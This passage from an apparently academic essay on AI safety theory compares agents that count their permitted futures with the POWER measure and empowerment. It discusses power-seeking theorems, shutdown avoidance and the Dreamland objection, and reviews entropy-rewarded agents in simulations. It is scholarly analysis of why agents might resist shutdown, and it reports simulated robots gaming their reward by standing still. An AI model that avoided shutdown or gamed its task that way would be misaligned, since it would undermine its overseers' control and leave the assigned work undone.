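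The two measures also agree for a very impatient agent. As the discount rate approaches 0, only the next step matters. If every action is deterministic and rewards are independent and uniform, POWER approaches n/(n + 1), where n is the number of different states the agent can reach in one step, which is also the one-step path count.

At longer horizons, the two rankings are less likely to agree, but they do in the three-room example. Over five steps, an agent in the terminal state has one path. An agent at spot a can either stay, which uses one step, or go to b and back, which uses two. Each path count is therefore the sum of the previous two, giving 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 for one to five steps. An agent at spot c has two choices at every step, so it has 2⁵ = 32 paths. POWER ranks the states in the same order, with values at a discount rate of 0.9 of 0.5 for the terminal state, 0.588 for a and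 0.667 for c.

Suppose we can match each state reachable from a with a different state reachable from c, with a matched to c, so that every possible move in the left room corresponds to a possible move in the right room. Different paths from a then correspond to different paths from c, so c has at least as many paths at any horizon. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, c also has at least as much POWER, because the agent can copy any plan from the left room in the right one.

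The restricted hospital has no such match between corridor and office, but both measures still rank the office first, the corridor second and the off state last. From the office the robot can go anywhere it could go from the corridor, and it can also switch off, so the office has exactly one more path at every horizon. The agreement is slightly fragile, because the office's lead in POWER shrinks to zero as the discount rate approaches 1.

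### Paths that no goal requires

Only two of the 32 paths from spot c can be uniquely best for a goal that rewards states. The other 30 include some wandering between c and d. This wandering doesn't change the ranking in the three-room example, because the left room has less of it and also has less POWER, but it can reverse the ranking in other environments.

An agent in one of two connected rooms, free to stay or cross at each step, has 2ʰ paths over h steps. An agent in a hall with three doors, each leading to a room it can never leave, has three paths at any horizon. The hall has more paths at one step (three to two), but the connected rooms have more at two steps (four to three) and at ten (1,024 to three). Yet the hall has higher POWER at every discount rate, 3/4 compared with 2/3 for the connected rooms. Even a hall with a thousand doors, whose POWER is about 0.999, has fewer paths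 over ten steps than the two connected rooms.

Foster's assumptions help to explain the reversal. Counting matches Arrow's measure if every ordering of the items, here paths, is possible. If goals reward only states, many orderings of paths are impossible. For example, no such goal ranks "left, right, right, left" above both staying left and staying right. With long horizons, the count mostly measures how fast the number of paths grows, which depends more on the number of loops than on the number of states.

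The two measures agree again if goals can assign value to whole paths. If each of the 2ʰ paths had its own independent value, the best would be worth 2ʰ/(2ʰ + 1) on average, so more paths would always mean more value. Some jobs plausibly have goals of this kind. A night guard may have to patrol two rooms in a certain order, and a courier may have to go back and forth. A modeller can express such goals by including a record of past visits in the state, so that each path ends in a different state.

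Whether the path count overstates the robot's useful options therefore depends on what people may later ask of it. The extra paths are useful if people might want it to visit rooms in a particular sequence, but nearly all of the 1,024 paths are redundant if they only care which room it ends up in.

### Options with equal or similar values

Counting also goes wrong when options duplicate one another. Suppose n final states fall into m groups, with equal values inside each group and independent values across groups. The best of the n states is then the best of m values, which averages m/(m + 1). For six storerooms in two groups of three identical rooms, the average is 2/3. For three different rooms it is 3/4, so they rank higher by average value even though counting ranks the six storerooms higher.

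Barberà and colleagues note the same worry about freedom, that several similar options may provide less of it than the same number of distinct ones. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, responded by ranking menus by the range of their options instead of the number.

Duplicates can also mislead a counting agent about compliance, even if it does not care about values. Suppose the agent keeps futures open in case people impose a new rule, and that the rule will close off each kind of room with probability 1/2, independently. An agent with the six storerooms keeps a permitted room unless the rule closes both groups, so its chance of keeping one is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. An agent with three different rooms has fewer rooms but a higher chance, 1 − 1/8 = 7/8.

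Real options are usually similar but not identical. Suppose that with probability r all the final states have the same value, and that otherwise their values are independent. Each value is still uniform, and any two have correlation r. The best of n states then has an average value of r/2 + (1 − r) × n/(n + 1).

| Number of final states | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
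| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.550 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| Limit for very many | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.600 |

Within each column, more states are better, so the two rankings agree as long as all the sets being compared have the same correlation. Across columns, the rankings can disagree badly. For example, any number of final states with a correlation of 0.8 is worth less than two independent ones.

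POWER avoids this mistake only if the modeller puts the correlation into the reward distribution. If the modeller gives the six storerooms independent rewards, their POWER is 6/7, and the duplicates inflate it just as they inflate the count.

### Outcomes that chance decides

Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two final states, whatever the agent does. There are two possible paths, the same number as if the agent could choose between the states. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 for the coin toss and 2/3 for the choice. A lottery over a thousand final states would have a thousand paths, but its POWER would still be 1/2, the same as for a single final state.

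Economists such as Barberà and colleagues distinguish sets from which the agent chooses from sets in which chance determines the outcome. When chance determines the outcome, adding an option can make a set worse, because someone who prefers x to y will also prefer getting x for certain to a lottery over both. Foster cites Walter Bossert's observation that Pattanaik and Xu's approach assumes people completely control their choices. Counting state paths makes the same assumption, even in environments where it is false. The compliant share would not distinguish the lottery from the choice, because all action sequences are compliant in both, so both have a share of 1. Counting visit distributions would distinguish them, since the lottery has only one.

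Chance can make the two measures disagree even when every final state has an independent value and the agent chooses freely at the end. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one door leads to a room with one exit or a room with nine. Another door always leads to a room with four exits. Each exit leads to a different final state.

- The risky door has ten possible paths in all, or five on average. The safe door has four.
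- The average POWER behind the risky door is (1/2 + 9/10)/2 = 0.7. Behind the safe door it is 4/5.

An agent that counts final states takes the risky door, while one that seeks POWER takes the safe one, because each further final state adds less to POWER than the one before. A second final state adds 1/6 to POWER and an eleventh adds only 1/132, but each adds one to the count. The two measures rank rooms the same way when the contents are certain, but their rankings can differ when the agent has to average over rooms. Nehring (1999) gives axioms for decisions of this kind, where the menu a person ends up with depends on chance. People who satisfy them maximise the expected utility of the best item on the menu, as the agent seeking POWER does here.

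### Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland Problem, a redrawn version of shutdown, challenges both measures. The agent at the junction has the same three choices as before, but shutdown now leads to a network of states that it can never leave, though it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that favoured the right room over the left then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room. Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers could deal with the threat of shutdown avoidance by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they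 can insist that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the dream states are much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, but he points out that it abandons the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, which was that shutdown is only one state and the alternatives are many.

The objection applies even more strongly to counting. If Dreamland has ten states and the agent can also stay in each of them, then with independent uniform rewards a dream state has a POWER of 10/11, or about 0.909, compared with 0.667 for spot c. Over five steps, the dream state has 10⁵ = 100,000 paths, compared with 32 for spot c. Adding states can increase the count without limit, while POWER here can never exceed 1.

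Defenders of POWER can partly answer this by choosing a reward distribution in which all the dream states share one reward. Dreamland's POWER is then 1/2, the same as an ordinary shutdown state's. But this does not solve the problem for the theorems about most distributions, because those theorems shuffle rewards among all the states. In many of the shuffled versions, some dream states have different rewards and states in the other rooms share one.

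A counting agent has no rewards to correlate, so its designers would have to change what it counts. They could merge states before counting, so that ten ways of dreaming become one state with one path, but they would have to decide which states to merge. If they merged all the states that satisfy the present constraints, every safe state would have a count of 1 and the agent could not rank them. It might be better to merge states only when no rule or request that people could plausibly make would distinguish between them. This test would merge the dream states, because nobody is likely to care which dream the agent is having, but would keep the office and the corridor separate. However, it requires a judgement about what people may want, which counting was supposed to avoid.

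Positive duties offer some protection even without merging. The duty to be in the office at the third step, which left the switched-off robot with no compliant path, would also remove all 100,000 paths through Dreamland. But this only works for duties that people have already written down. An agent that keeps its futures open for errands nobody has thought of yet would still count every path through Dreamland.

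### Empowerment

Empowerment, which is often used to study how agents can behave usefully without a specific goal, falls between counting futures and averaging their value. Turner and colleagues compare it with POWER. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and what it observes a fixed number of steps later. It measures how strongly the agent's choice of actions could determine where it ends up. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in that many steps, counting states its sensors can't tell apart as one.

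Like a path count, empowerment needs a horizon and ignores how good anything is. But it counts destinations instead of routes, so it avoids the problem with wandering. The two connected rooms have an empowerment of log 2 and the hall with three doors has log 3, which matches the order of their POWER. Empowerment also handles the coin toss correctly, since an agent facing the lottery has an empowerment of zero because nothing it does affects the outcome. One step before the exits, the average empowerment is (log 1 + log 9)/2 = log 3 behind the risky door and log 4 behind the safe door, so the safe door again ranks higher.

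Duplicate states can still make empowerment disagree with POWER, depending on what the agent's sensors distinguish. If the agent can tell the six storerooms apart, they give it an empowerment of log 6, compared with log 3 for the three different rooms. If its sensors register only the kind of room, the storerooms drop to log 2 and the ranking agrees with POWER. Dreamland likewise has an empowerment of log 10 for an agent that can distinguish its ten states and zero for one that cannot. Choosing the sensors is therefore one way to decide which states to merge.

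Empowerment counts only destinations, so it does not reflect the fact that the agent cannot stop at b. Spots a and c both have an empowerment of log 2, because from either one the agent can reach either of two places after any given number of steps. Turner and colleagues give two further objections. In some environments, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a value as the horizon grows. In others, empowerment does not reflect the agent's control over what happens along the way.

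A simple case of the second problem involves two buildings, each with two staircases and two roof terraces where the agent can stay. In the first building, each staircase leads to its own terrace. In the second, both staircases lead to both terraces. In both buildings the agent can reach two places in one step and two places in two steps, so its empowerment is the same. But it has two paths in the first building and four in the second, where it can choose the better staircase and the better terrace separately. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, its POWER is about 0.617 in the first and 0.667 in the second, so POWER ranks the second building higher, as the path count does and empowerment does not.

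Turner and colleagues suggest that one could repair empowerment by considering whole trajectories, provided they come from policies that always take the same action in the same state. When each action has only one possible result, this amounts to counting the different paths such policies produce, which removes most of the wandering. Spot c has three such paths, spot a has two and the terminal state has one, which matches their order by POWER. The two connected rooms and the hall now have three paths each, whereas before the rooms had 1,024 and the hall had three. If one also drops the dominated path, which alternates forever, the rooms have two paths and the hall still has three, the same order as POWER gives. But c then has two paths, as does a, so the count no longer separates them.

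## Does a "most cases" theorem hold for agents that count?

A version of the theorem holds for counting agents, but it concerns most constraint sets instead of most goals. Suppose one branch of the environment contains a copy of another. Across all the versions of a constraint set made by shuffling which states it forbids, the first branch has the higher count in at least as many versions as the second does. The derivation below is new, though its main step comes from Turner and colleagues' proof for reward functions.

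### Why the 2021 theorems do not apply directly

Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function. A counting agent has one fixed aim, so there is no goal to vary. Writing that aim as a reward function does not solve the problem. In the restricted hospital, the three-step counts are 11 for the corridor, 12 for the office and 1 for the off state. If the robot gets these counts as rewards, the theorems cover all six ways of assigning the three numbers to the three states, but only one assignment gives each state its own count. The other five, including those that give 12 to the off state, describe robots that do not count futures, so their behaviour is no evidence about a robot that does.

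Counting agents differ in their constraint sets. For example, two robots may both count compliant futures, but one must keep out of the ward and the other out of the office. The 2021 theorems don't vary the constraint set either, because forbidding a state changes which moves are available, and the theorems hold the available moves fixed.

### Retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent finds the best option. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable setting, or parameter, which could be a utility function, a reward used in training or just a number. Let f(A | θ) measure how strongly the rule favours the set of outcomes A under the setting θ, for instance by the probability that it picks something in A. The rule is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation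 φ reverses every verdict for A:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

In every orbit, at least as many settings favour B as favour A, because φ pairs each setting that favours A with a different one that favours B.

A stronger version uses n permutations. If each permutation reverses every verdict for A, the rule can accept every shuffled setting, and no two permutations ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

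Their main example is a game of Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximiser dies under two of them and survives under four, the same split as for the hospital robot's three rewards. A minimiser produces the same split. A satisficer picks at random among the endings worth at least some threshold, say 3. It is certain to survive in the two cases where death is worth 0, and equally likely to live or die in the other four. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two cases and less likely in none. By contrast, no permutation can retarget a "stubborn" rule that always picks death.

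The satisficer is close to a counting agent. Suppose every permitted final state is worth 1, every forbidden one is worth 0, and the threshold is 1. The satisficer's chance of picking something in a set is then the number of permitted final states in that set divided by the total number of permitted final states. Ranking sets by this chance is the same as ranking them by compliant count, and shuffling the ones and zeros is the same as shuffling which final states are forbidden. So for an agent that counts permitted final states, the "most cases" result follows from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about satisficers. An agent that counts paths needs a separate argument, because one forbidden state can block many paths.

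### Swapping the forbidden states

An agent at a junction chooses between a left door and a right door. The argument needs three conditions:

- Once through the left door, the agent can never leave the left branch.
- Every state in the left branch has its own counterpart in the right branch. The two entrances are counterparts, and whenever the agent can move from one left-hand state to another, it can also move between their counterparts.
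- The left-hand states and their counterparts do not overlap.

Let K be a set of forbidden states, and let K* be the set obtained from K by swapping each left-hand state with its counterpart, so that K* forbids either one exactly when K forbids the other. Let left(K) and right(K) be the number of compliant paths from the left and right entrances, respectively, over some fixed number of steps.

Take any path behind the left door that complies with K. It stays in the left branch, so replacing each state with its counterpart gives a possible path behind the right door, and that path complies with K*. Different paths have different replacements, so right(K*) is at least left(K). Swapping twice restores K, so right(K) is also at least left(K*). If the left door has strictly more compliant paths under K, then:

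right(K*) ≥ left(K) > right(K) ≥ left(K*)

The right door therefore has strictly more compliant futures under K*. Every constraint set that favours the left door has its own partner that favours the right, so in each orbit at least as many members favour the right door as the left. The same swap works for a duty to be in a certain state at a certain step, because the replacement path reaches the counterpart state at the same step.

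A lemma in the appendix to Turner and Tadepalli's paper extends this to several copies. It requires that neither relabelling the outcomes and the parameter together nor adding outcomes to a set ever lowers f. The compliant count meets both requirements. So if the right branch contains n separate copies of everything beyond the left entrance, and the rules never forbid the entrances, at least n times as many constraint sets favour the right door as the left.

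### One final state against two

In the smallest useful example, the left door leads to a room whose only exit leads to final state a. The right door leads to a room with two exits, one to final state b and one to final state c. The rules can forbid only final states. To calculate the compliant share, suppose the agent has two actions in each room. In the left room, both actions lead to a.

| Forbidden | Compliant paths, left | Compliant paths, right | Higher count | Higher share |
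|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | right | right |
| b | 1 | 1 | tie | left |
| c | 1 | 1 | tie | left |
| a and b | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| a and c | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| b and c | 1 | 0 | left | left |

If the rules forbid one state, the count strictly favours the right door in one case and the left in none. If they forbid two, it strictly favours the right in two cases and the left in one. The right side contains two copies of the left, so the lemma requires at least twice as many constraint sets to favour the right as favour the left. Both tallies satisfy this.

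When the rules forbid few states, the result holds in every case, not just in most. Suppose the right door leads to ten final states and the left door to four. Each forbidden state reduces this difference of six by at most one, so no constraint set that forbids six states or fewer can favour the left. By contrast, if a reward maximiser's goal gives all fourteen states different rewards, the best one is on the left in 4/14 of the orbit, or about 29 per cent.

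But "at least as many" also allows a tie. In the three-room example, an agent at spot c has 32 five-step paths and an agent at spot a has 13. Forbidding a or b favours the right room, and forbidding c or d favours the left, so each room is favoured in two cases. The rooms also tie if the rules forbid two or three of the four spots. The right room's extra freedom affects the result only when all four spots are permitted.

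### Bottlenecks, shares and detours

Having more paths is not enough if the larger branch contains no copy of the smaller one. Suppose the left door opens into a lobby with two final rooms off it, while the right door opens into a row of six corridor sections with three final rooms at the far end. The agent cannot wait in the lobby or the corridor. Over six steps the right door has three paths and the left door two. Now forbid one of the twelve states:

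- Forbidding any of the six corridor sections blocks all three paths on the right, so the left door wins.
- Forbidding the lobby or either of its rooms leaves the right door ahead, which makes three cases.
- Forbidding one of the three rooms on the right produces a tie.

The left door wins 6 to 3, although it has fewer paths when nothing is forbidden. All the futures on the right depend on the same corridor, so one rule can remove them all.

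The compliant share fails for a different reason. Adding outcomes to a set can lower its share. In the one-against-two example with one forbidden state, the left door has the higher share in two of the three cases, and the right door has it in the other. An agent that ranks states by share would therefore prefer the smaller branch under most one-state prohibitions, while an agent that ranks them by count never would.

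Counting also removes a complication in the original theory. In the hall with doors to an attic and a landing, the attic was a detour for most goals despite its higher POWER. A counting agent has no further goal that a detour could delay. With nothing forbidden, the attic has seven three-step paths and the landing has four, so the agent takes the attic door. The swap argument does not cover this layout, because the landing belongs to both branches, but the tally still favours the attic 2 to 1 if the rules forbid one of the three places, and is tied at 1 to 1 if they forbid two.

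### Rules that people write

Weighting every member of an orbit equally is as doubtful for rules as for goals, because people do not choose rules at random. Turner and colleagues expect AI designers to try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

A realistic distribution over rules can reverse the majority. In the one-against-two example, suppose a is a cupboard that the rules never forbid, while b and c are busy rooms, each forbidden independently with probability 0.7. The right door has the higher count only if both rooms are permitted, which happens with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The left door has the higher count if both are forbidden, which happens with probability 0.7² = 0.49.

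Adding rooms makes the right door more likely to lead, as long as the rules treat each room independently. With ten busy rooms instead of two, the right door leads about 85 per cent of the time and the left door about 3 per cent. But people often write rules for whole categories of places. If all the busy rooms are in the surgical wing, and there is a 70 per cent chance of a rule against entering that wing, the left door leads 70 per cent of the time, however many rooms there are.

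A rule that the agent must accept shutdown when ordered is an extreme case. If nine other states are available, the rule forbids all nine. It is therefore one of ten rules in its orbit, but people would choose it deliberately.

The philosopher Gallow, defending his work on what an agent's desires are likely to favour, asks anyone who rejects his probabilities over desires to say which ones they would use instead. It is fair to ask the same about probabilities over rules. "Most constraint sets favour the right door" is true when the sets in each orbit are weighted equally, but a forecast about real rules needs weights that reflect how people write them.

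### Does it matter what a different agent would do?

Thorstad, who published an earlier version of his criticism as *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises a more basic objection, which he calls the motivational inertness of involution. He imagines an agent at the three-way junction that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down. Swapping some of the values, which is an involution, would produce an agent that prefers one of the rooms, but Thorstad points out that the original agent "maximizes her values and not involutions thereof".

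Thorstad thinks the most natural way to rescue the argument is to treat the versions of an agent with swapped values as agents that could easily have existed. On this reading, an agent that is willing to shut down was lucky, because slightly different training would have given it other values. He replies with an example about himself. He could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He does not think he could easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but makes him no more likely to commit one.

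Turner and Tadepalli link permuted settings to real systems by applying retargetability to the process that trains an agent. One of their examples is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. They argue that DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere cannot make it go there. Go-Explore, a later method that records how to return to places it has found, should respond to many rewards. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable.

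If they are right, developers with a good training method could have produced an agent with quite different aims. But this does not show that developers would be equally likely to choose each possible setting, or that a capable agent could easily end up with any of the permuted values. So Thorstad's objection still counts against using the orbit result as a forecast.

This objection has somewhat less force when the parameter is a list of rules. Swapped moral values are hard to imagine, but a clerk who confuses two room numbers when listing a robot's forbidden rooms permutes its constraint set. A different hospital may also forbid an otherwise identical robot from entering different rooms. These lists are close to the actual one, though not equally likely.

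### When the agent is known to value the count

Thorstad's objection does not apply to a prediction about an agent when we know its rules and know that it values the count. In the restricted hospital, for example, a robot that wants the higher count will stay out of the cupboard. This prediction does not depend on other constraint sets or on luck.

A reward maximiser keeps its options open only as a means to its goal, so predicting whether it will enter the cupboard requires knowing that goal or having probabilities over possible goals. A counting agent's aim is to keep options open, so we can predict its choice from that aim and the layout.

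It is harder to explain why an agent would have this aim. Thorstad argues that we can infer little about a particular agent from facts about most value functions without assumptions about how it learns and what environment trained it. The claim that an agent counts its compliant futures needs those assumptions too. A wish to obey the rules is not enough to explain the counting, because a perfect agent whose rules are fixed and known needs only one compliant future.

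The agent's reason for having the aim also affects what it would do. In the one-against-two example with b forbidden, a robot guarding against slips ranks the doors by compliant share and goes left, where no slip can break a rule. A robot preparing for unknown requests ranks the doors by count and is indifferent between them.

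## How do agents that keep many permitted futures open behave in practice?

In simulations, agents rewarded for varied action avoid places where constraints remove some of their options, even when they could easily obey them. They also wander a good deal, and some stop doing their tasks. The experimenters did not program these agents to count futures, but under simple conditions rewarding varied action has the same effect.

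### Why varied action amounts to a count

The usual measure of variety is entropy. If an agent chooses among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of its choice is minus the sum of p × ln p. With n options, entropy is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, only when all n are equally likely.

Suppose each action has only one possible result, and let M be the compliant count by action sequences, meaning the number of h-step action sequences that break no constraint. A policy that obeys the constraints spreads its probability over those M sequences, so the entropy of its future can't exceed ln M. The agent can always reach this maximum by choosing each action with a probability equal to the number of permitted sequences left after that action, divided by the number available before it. The expected entropies of successive choices add up to the entropy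 of the whole future, so an agent that gets an entropy bonus at every step, with no discounting and no other reward, maximises that total.

In the hospital without the ward and the ramp, a robot starting in the corridor has 11 permitted three-step sequences, assuming it has only one action once switched off. Five begin with waiting and six with going to the office, so it should wait with probability 5/11. If it is still in the corridor, it should wait with probability 2/5 when two steps are left and 1/2 when one is left. The chance of waiting three times is therefore 5/11 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/11, and each of the other ten sequences has the same chance. The entropy is ln 11, about 2.40. A robot that chose uniformly among its permitted actions at each step would reach only 2.34.

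The entropy-maximising robot ranks states as a counting agent does. But where a counting agent moves to the state with the highest count, the robot picks one of its permitted futures at random, so it occasionally takes an action that leaves it few options. With ten steps left in the office, it has 1,536 permitted sequences, and only one starts with entering the cupboard, so it enters with probability 1/1,536.

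Duplicate actions raise this kind of entropy unless the designer normalises it for the number of available actions. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent averages the logarithms of the counts instead of the counts themselves. It therefore prefers the safe door with four exits to the risky door with one or nine, even though the risky door has more exits on average. POWER and empowerment are also higher for the safe door.

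### The growth rate, and what discounting changes

A table of permitted moves makes long horizons easier to handle. Each row is a starting state, and a 1 means the robot can reach that column's state in one step.

| From | Corridor | Office | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row totals, 2, 3 and 1, are the one-step counts. Multiplying this matrix by the column of one-step counts gives the two-step counts (5, 6 and 1), and each further multiplication adds a step. In the long run, each multiplication scales the largest counts by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 2 here. The office has 3 × 2ʰ⁻¹ paths over h steps, and the corridor has one fewer.

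This growth rate explains several earlier results. It is 2 for a pair of connected rooms and 1 for a hall whose doors lead to rooms with no exit, so the connected rooms eventually offer more permitted futures than the hall, however many doors it has. For the left-hand room in the three-room example, where the agent can't stop at spot b, it is about 1.62. States that can reach each other share a growth rate, and their counts differ by a roughly constant factor. *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010) gives the general formula for networks in which every move is reversible. The logarithm of the number of h-step paths between two places approaches h times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, plus a constant that depends on the two places.

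Most learning methods discount later rewards, and this changes the count. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, derive a rule for deterministic environments that one can write as follows:

W(s) = the sum of W(s′)^γ over the permitted actions at s, where s′ is the state that each action leads to

The logarithm of W is the highest discounted entropy the agent can achieve. If the discount factor γ were 1, the recursion for W would count the agent's permitted futures. With γ below 1, the agent shrinks the number of futures beyond each action before adding them up, so the total stays finite without a horizon.

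For two connected rooms, W = 2 × W^γ, so W = 2^(1/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9 this is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the same as the ten-step count. A hall with a thousand doors has W = 1,000 at any discount rate, which is slightly less than the connected rooms' W at γ = 0.9 but far more than their W of 4 at γ = 0.5.

A discounted agent also takes into account when its choices come, so it can behave differently from a counting agent with a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Suppose an agent can have ten doors now or twelve doors after one forced step. With a horizon of two or more steps, a counting agent prefers the twelve. At γ = 0.9, a discounted agent treats the twelve as equivalent to 12^0.9, or about 9.4, doors now, so it prefers the ten.

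### Where equally likely futures lead

Suppose a robot is in a row of five rooms, with a forbidden ward beyond each end. It can wait or move to a neighbouring room, so it has two permitted actions in each end room and three in the others. It makes all its long permitted futures equally likely, as an entropy-maximising agent with no discounting would.

In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008) work out where such a walker spends its time. Each place i has a positive number ψᵢ, its entry in the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue λ. Over a long horizon, the number of futures from i is proportional to ψᵢ. The walker moves from i to a neighbour j with probability ψⱼ/(λψᵢ), and its long-run share of time at i is proportional to ψᵢ². In the row of five rooms, the ψ values are proportional to 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.5.

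| | Each end room | Each room next to an end | Middle room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step count | 13 | 22 | 25 |
| Share of time, all long futures equally likely | 8.3% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Share of time, all permitted moves equally likely | 15.4% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Share of goals for which it is the best place to settle | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| POWER as γ nears 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The last two rows assume independent uniform rewards. A patient reward maximiser can reach any of the five rooms and stay there, so it has the same POWER everywhere and settles beside a forbidden ward as often as its goal favours that room. A very impatient maximiser has a POWER of 3/4 in the middle and 2/3 at an end, and this gap disappears as γ nears 1. But the middle room has about twice as many futures as an end room, however long the horizon. A robot that always moved to the highest count would walk to the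 middle and stay there.

The robot retreats from the end rooms only because the constraint removes one of its moves there. The rooms are not dangerous, since the robot never slips and could wait in one forever without breaking a rule. An ordinary wall would also make it retreat if the modeller removed the moves that run into the wall, so the retreat doesn't show any special regard for rules.

The effect is much stronger in larger spaces. Burda and colleagues took a 40-by-40 grid of places, joined at opposite edges, and removed between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the links at random. An ordinary random walker visits a place with a missing link three quarters as often as an intact one. When missing links are very rare, the walker with equally likely futures only visits the places near them less often. As they become more common, it spends most of its time in a single, nearly circular region, the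 largest one with no missing links.

They found the same on a ladder with missing rungs, where the walker ends up on the longest intact stretch. For a 500-rung ladder with a tenth of its rungs missing, their estimate implies a stretch of about 37 rungs. The walker gets there indirectly and may spend a long time in one fairly long intact stretch before it finds a longer one.

Letting the walker stay put would not change this pattern, since it adds 1 to every eigenvalue and keeps the same eigenvectors. With that option, a patient reward maximiser on the same 40 by 40 grid would have a POWER of 1600/1601 at every place, provided the remaining links still connected them all. So if the missing links are moves that rules forbid, a patient agent seeking POWER would have no reason to leave the places where rules apply, while one maximising the count of permitted futures may abandon most of the grid.

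### The fenced cliff

Massiani and colleagues look for this retreat in agents that also have a task. Their agents maximise ordinary reward plus discounted entropy multiplied by α, a setting called the temperature. When the temperature is zero, the agents maximise only reward.

The first environment is a small grid with three cliff squares in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and loses a point for every action until it reaches the right-hand column. It can try to move up, down, left or right, and it stays in place if it hits the edge of the grid. A fence removes any action that would take it over the cliff. The agent has three actions beside the cliff, so the entropy of its choice there is at most ln 3, or about 1.10. Elsewhere the limit is ln 4, or about 1.39.

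The agent's most likely route runs close to the cliff at low temperatures, but stays further away and takes longer at higher ones. When entropy is the only reward and γ = 0.95, the agent's most likely moves from the left side lead to the top-left corner rather than the target. The fence prevents falls in all these cases, so the agent is not guarding against accidents.

Whether the agent chooses the corner depends on what it counts. Two of the four actions there run into the edge and leave the agent in the corner, so only three different squares can come next. A square directly above the cliff also has three possible next squares. An agent that counted state paths would therefore have less reason to prefer the corner.

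Looking further than one step ahead also matters. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) uses the rating mentioned earlier, which counts a state's viable actions. In one example, a hovering spaceship can fall or use either of two thruster levels. At one height, only one of these three actions prevents an eventual crash, so that height scores 1. Massiani and colleagues object that adding up such scores along a route can be short-sighted. A state gets full credit for an action that leads somewhere with hardly any safe options, as long as the agent doesn't plan to take it. Rewarding the entropy of the agent's actual choices avoids this, because the agent earns credit for an option only by sometimes taking it and continuing from the resulting state.

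Raising the temperature also provably never lowers the total discounted entropy of the best policy. Suppose policy A is best at a low temperature and policy B at a higher one. If A had more entropy than B, raising the temperature would raise A's score more than B's, so B could not overtake it. As the temperature rises without limit, the best policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.

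### Tests with a pendulum and a hopping robot

To see whether retreat makes an agent safer, Massiani and colleagues trained agents without disturbances and then disturbed their actions in tests. In one task, the agent has to keep a pendulum within 90 degrees of upright. Its reward draws it towards an angle of 40 degrees, but its motor is too weak to stop the pendulum from falling once it leans that far. They trained 25 agents at each temperature, with a penalty for failure, and tested each one for 100 episodes. The agent took its most likely action at every step, and they added a random push of up to a set size. The motor's own range was −2 to 2.

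| Temperature | Success, pushes up to 1.0 | Pushes up to 1.6 | Pushes up to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% |

The agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright, which earned them less reward. They were much harder to knock over, although agents trained at the highest temperature did slightly worse than those trained at the next highest.

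Results for a simulated one-legged hopping robot are less regular. With pushes of up to half the motor's range, success rose from 31 per cent at temperature 0.1 to 92 per cent at 0.8, but was lower at 0.5 (54 per cent) than at 0.4 (67 per cent). Agents trained at the same temperature also varied widely. At high temperatures, some robots still hopped forward slowly, while others learned to collect the reward for staying upright by standing still, which is arguably the safest thing the robot can do but is not the task.

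These agents obeyed their constraints less strictly than the one behind the fence. If designers replace the fence with a penalty for going over the cliff, an entropy-rewarded agent still gives the forbidden action some probability, however large the penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty makes the agent's most likely action safe in every state from which it can still avoid failure. But for any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature will outweigh it. The entropy-rewarded agent weighs the constraint against its other rewards, which the counting agent never does.

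### Agents with no reward except variety

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues remove the task altogether. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent maximises the discounted entropy of its future actions and, optionally, of the states that follow. Most of their experiments use only action entropy. When each action has only one possible result, this makes the agent a discounted version of the counting agent, except that walls and hunger, rather than rules, limit its actions.

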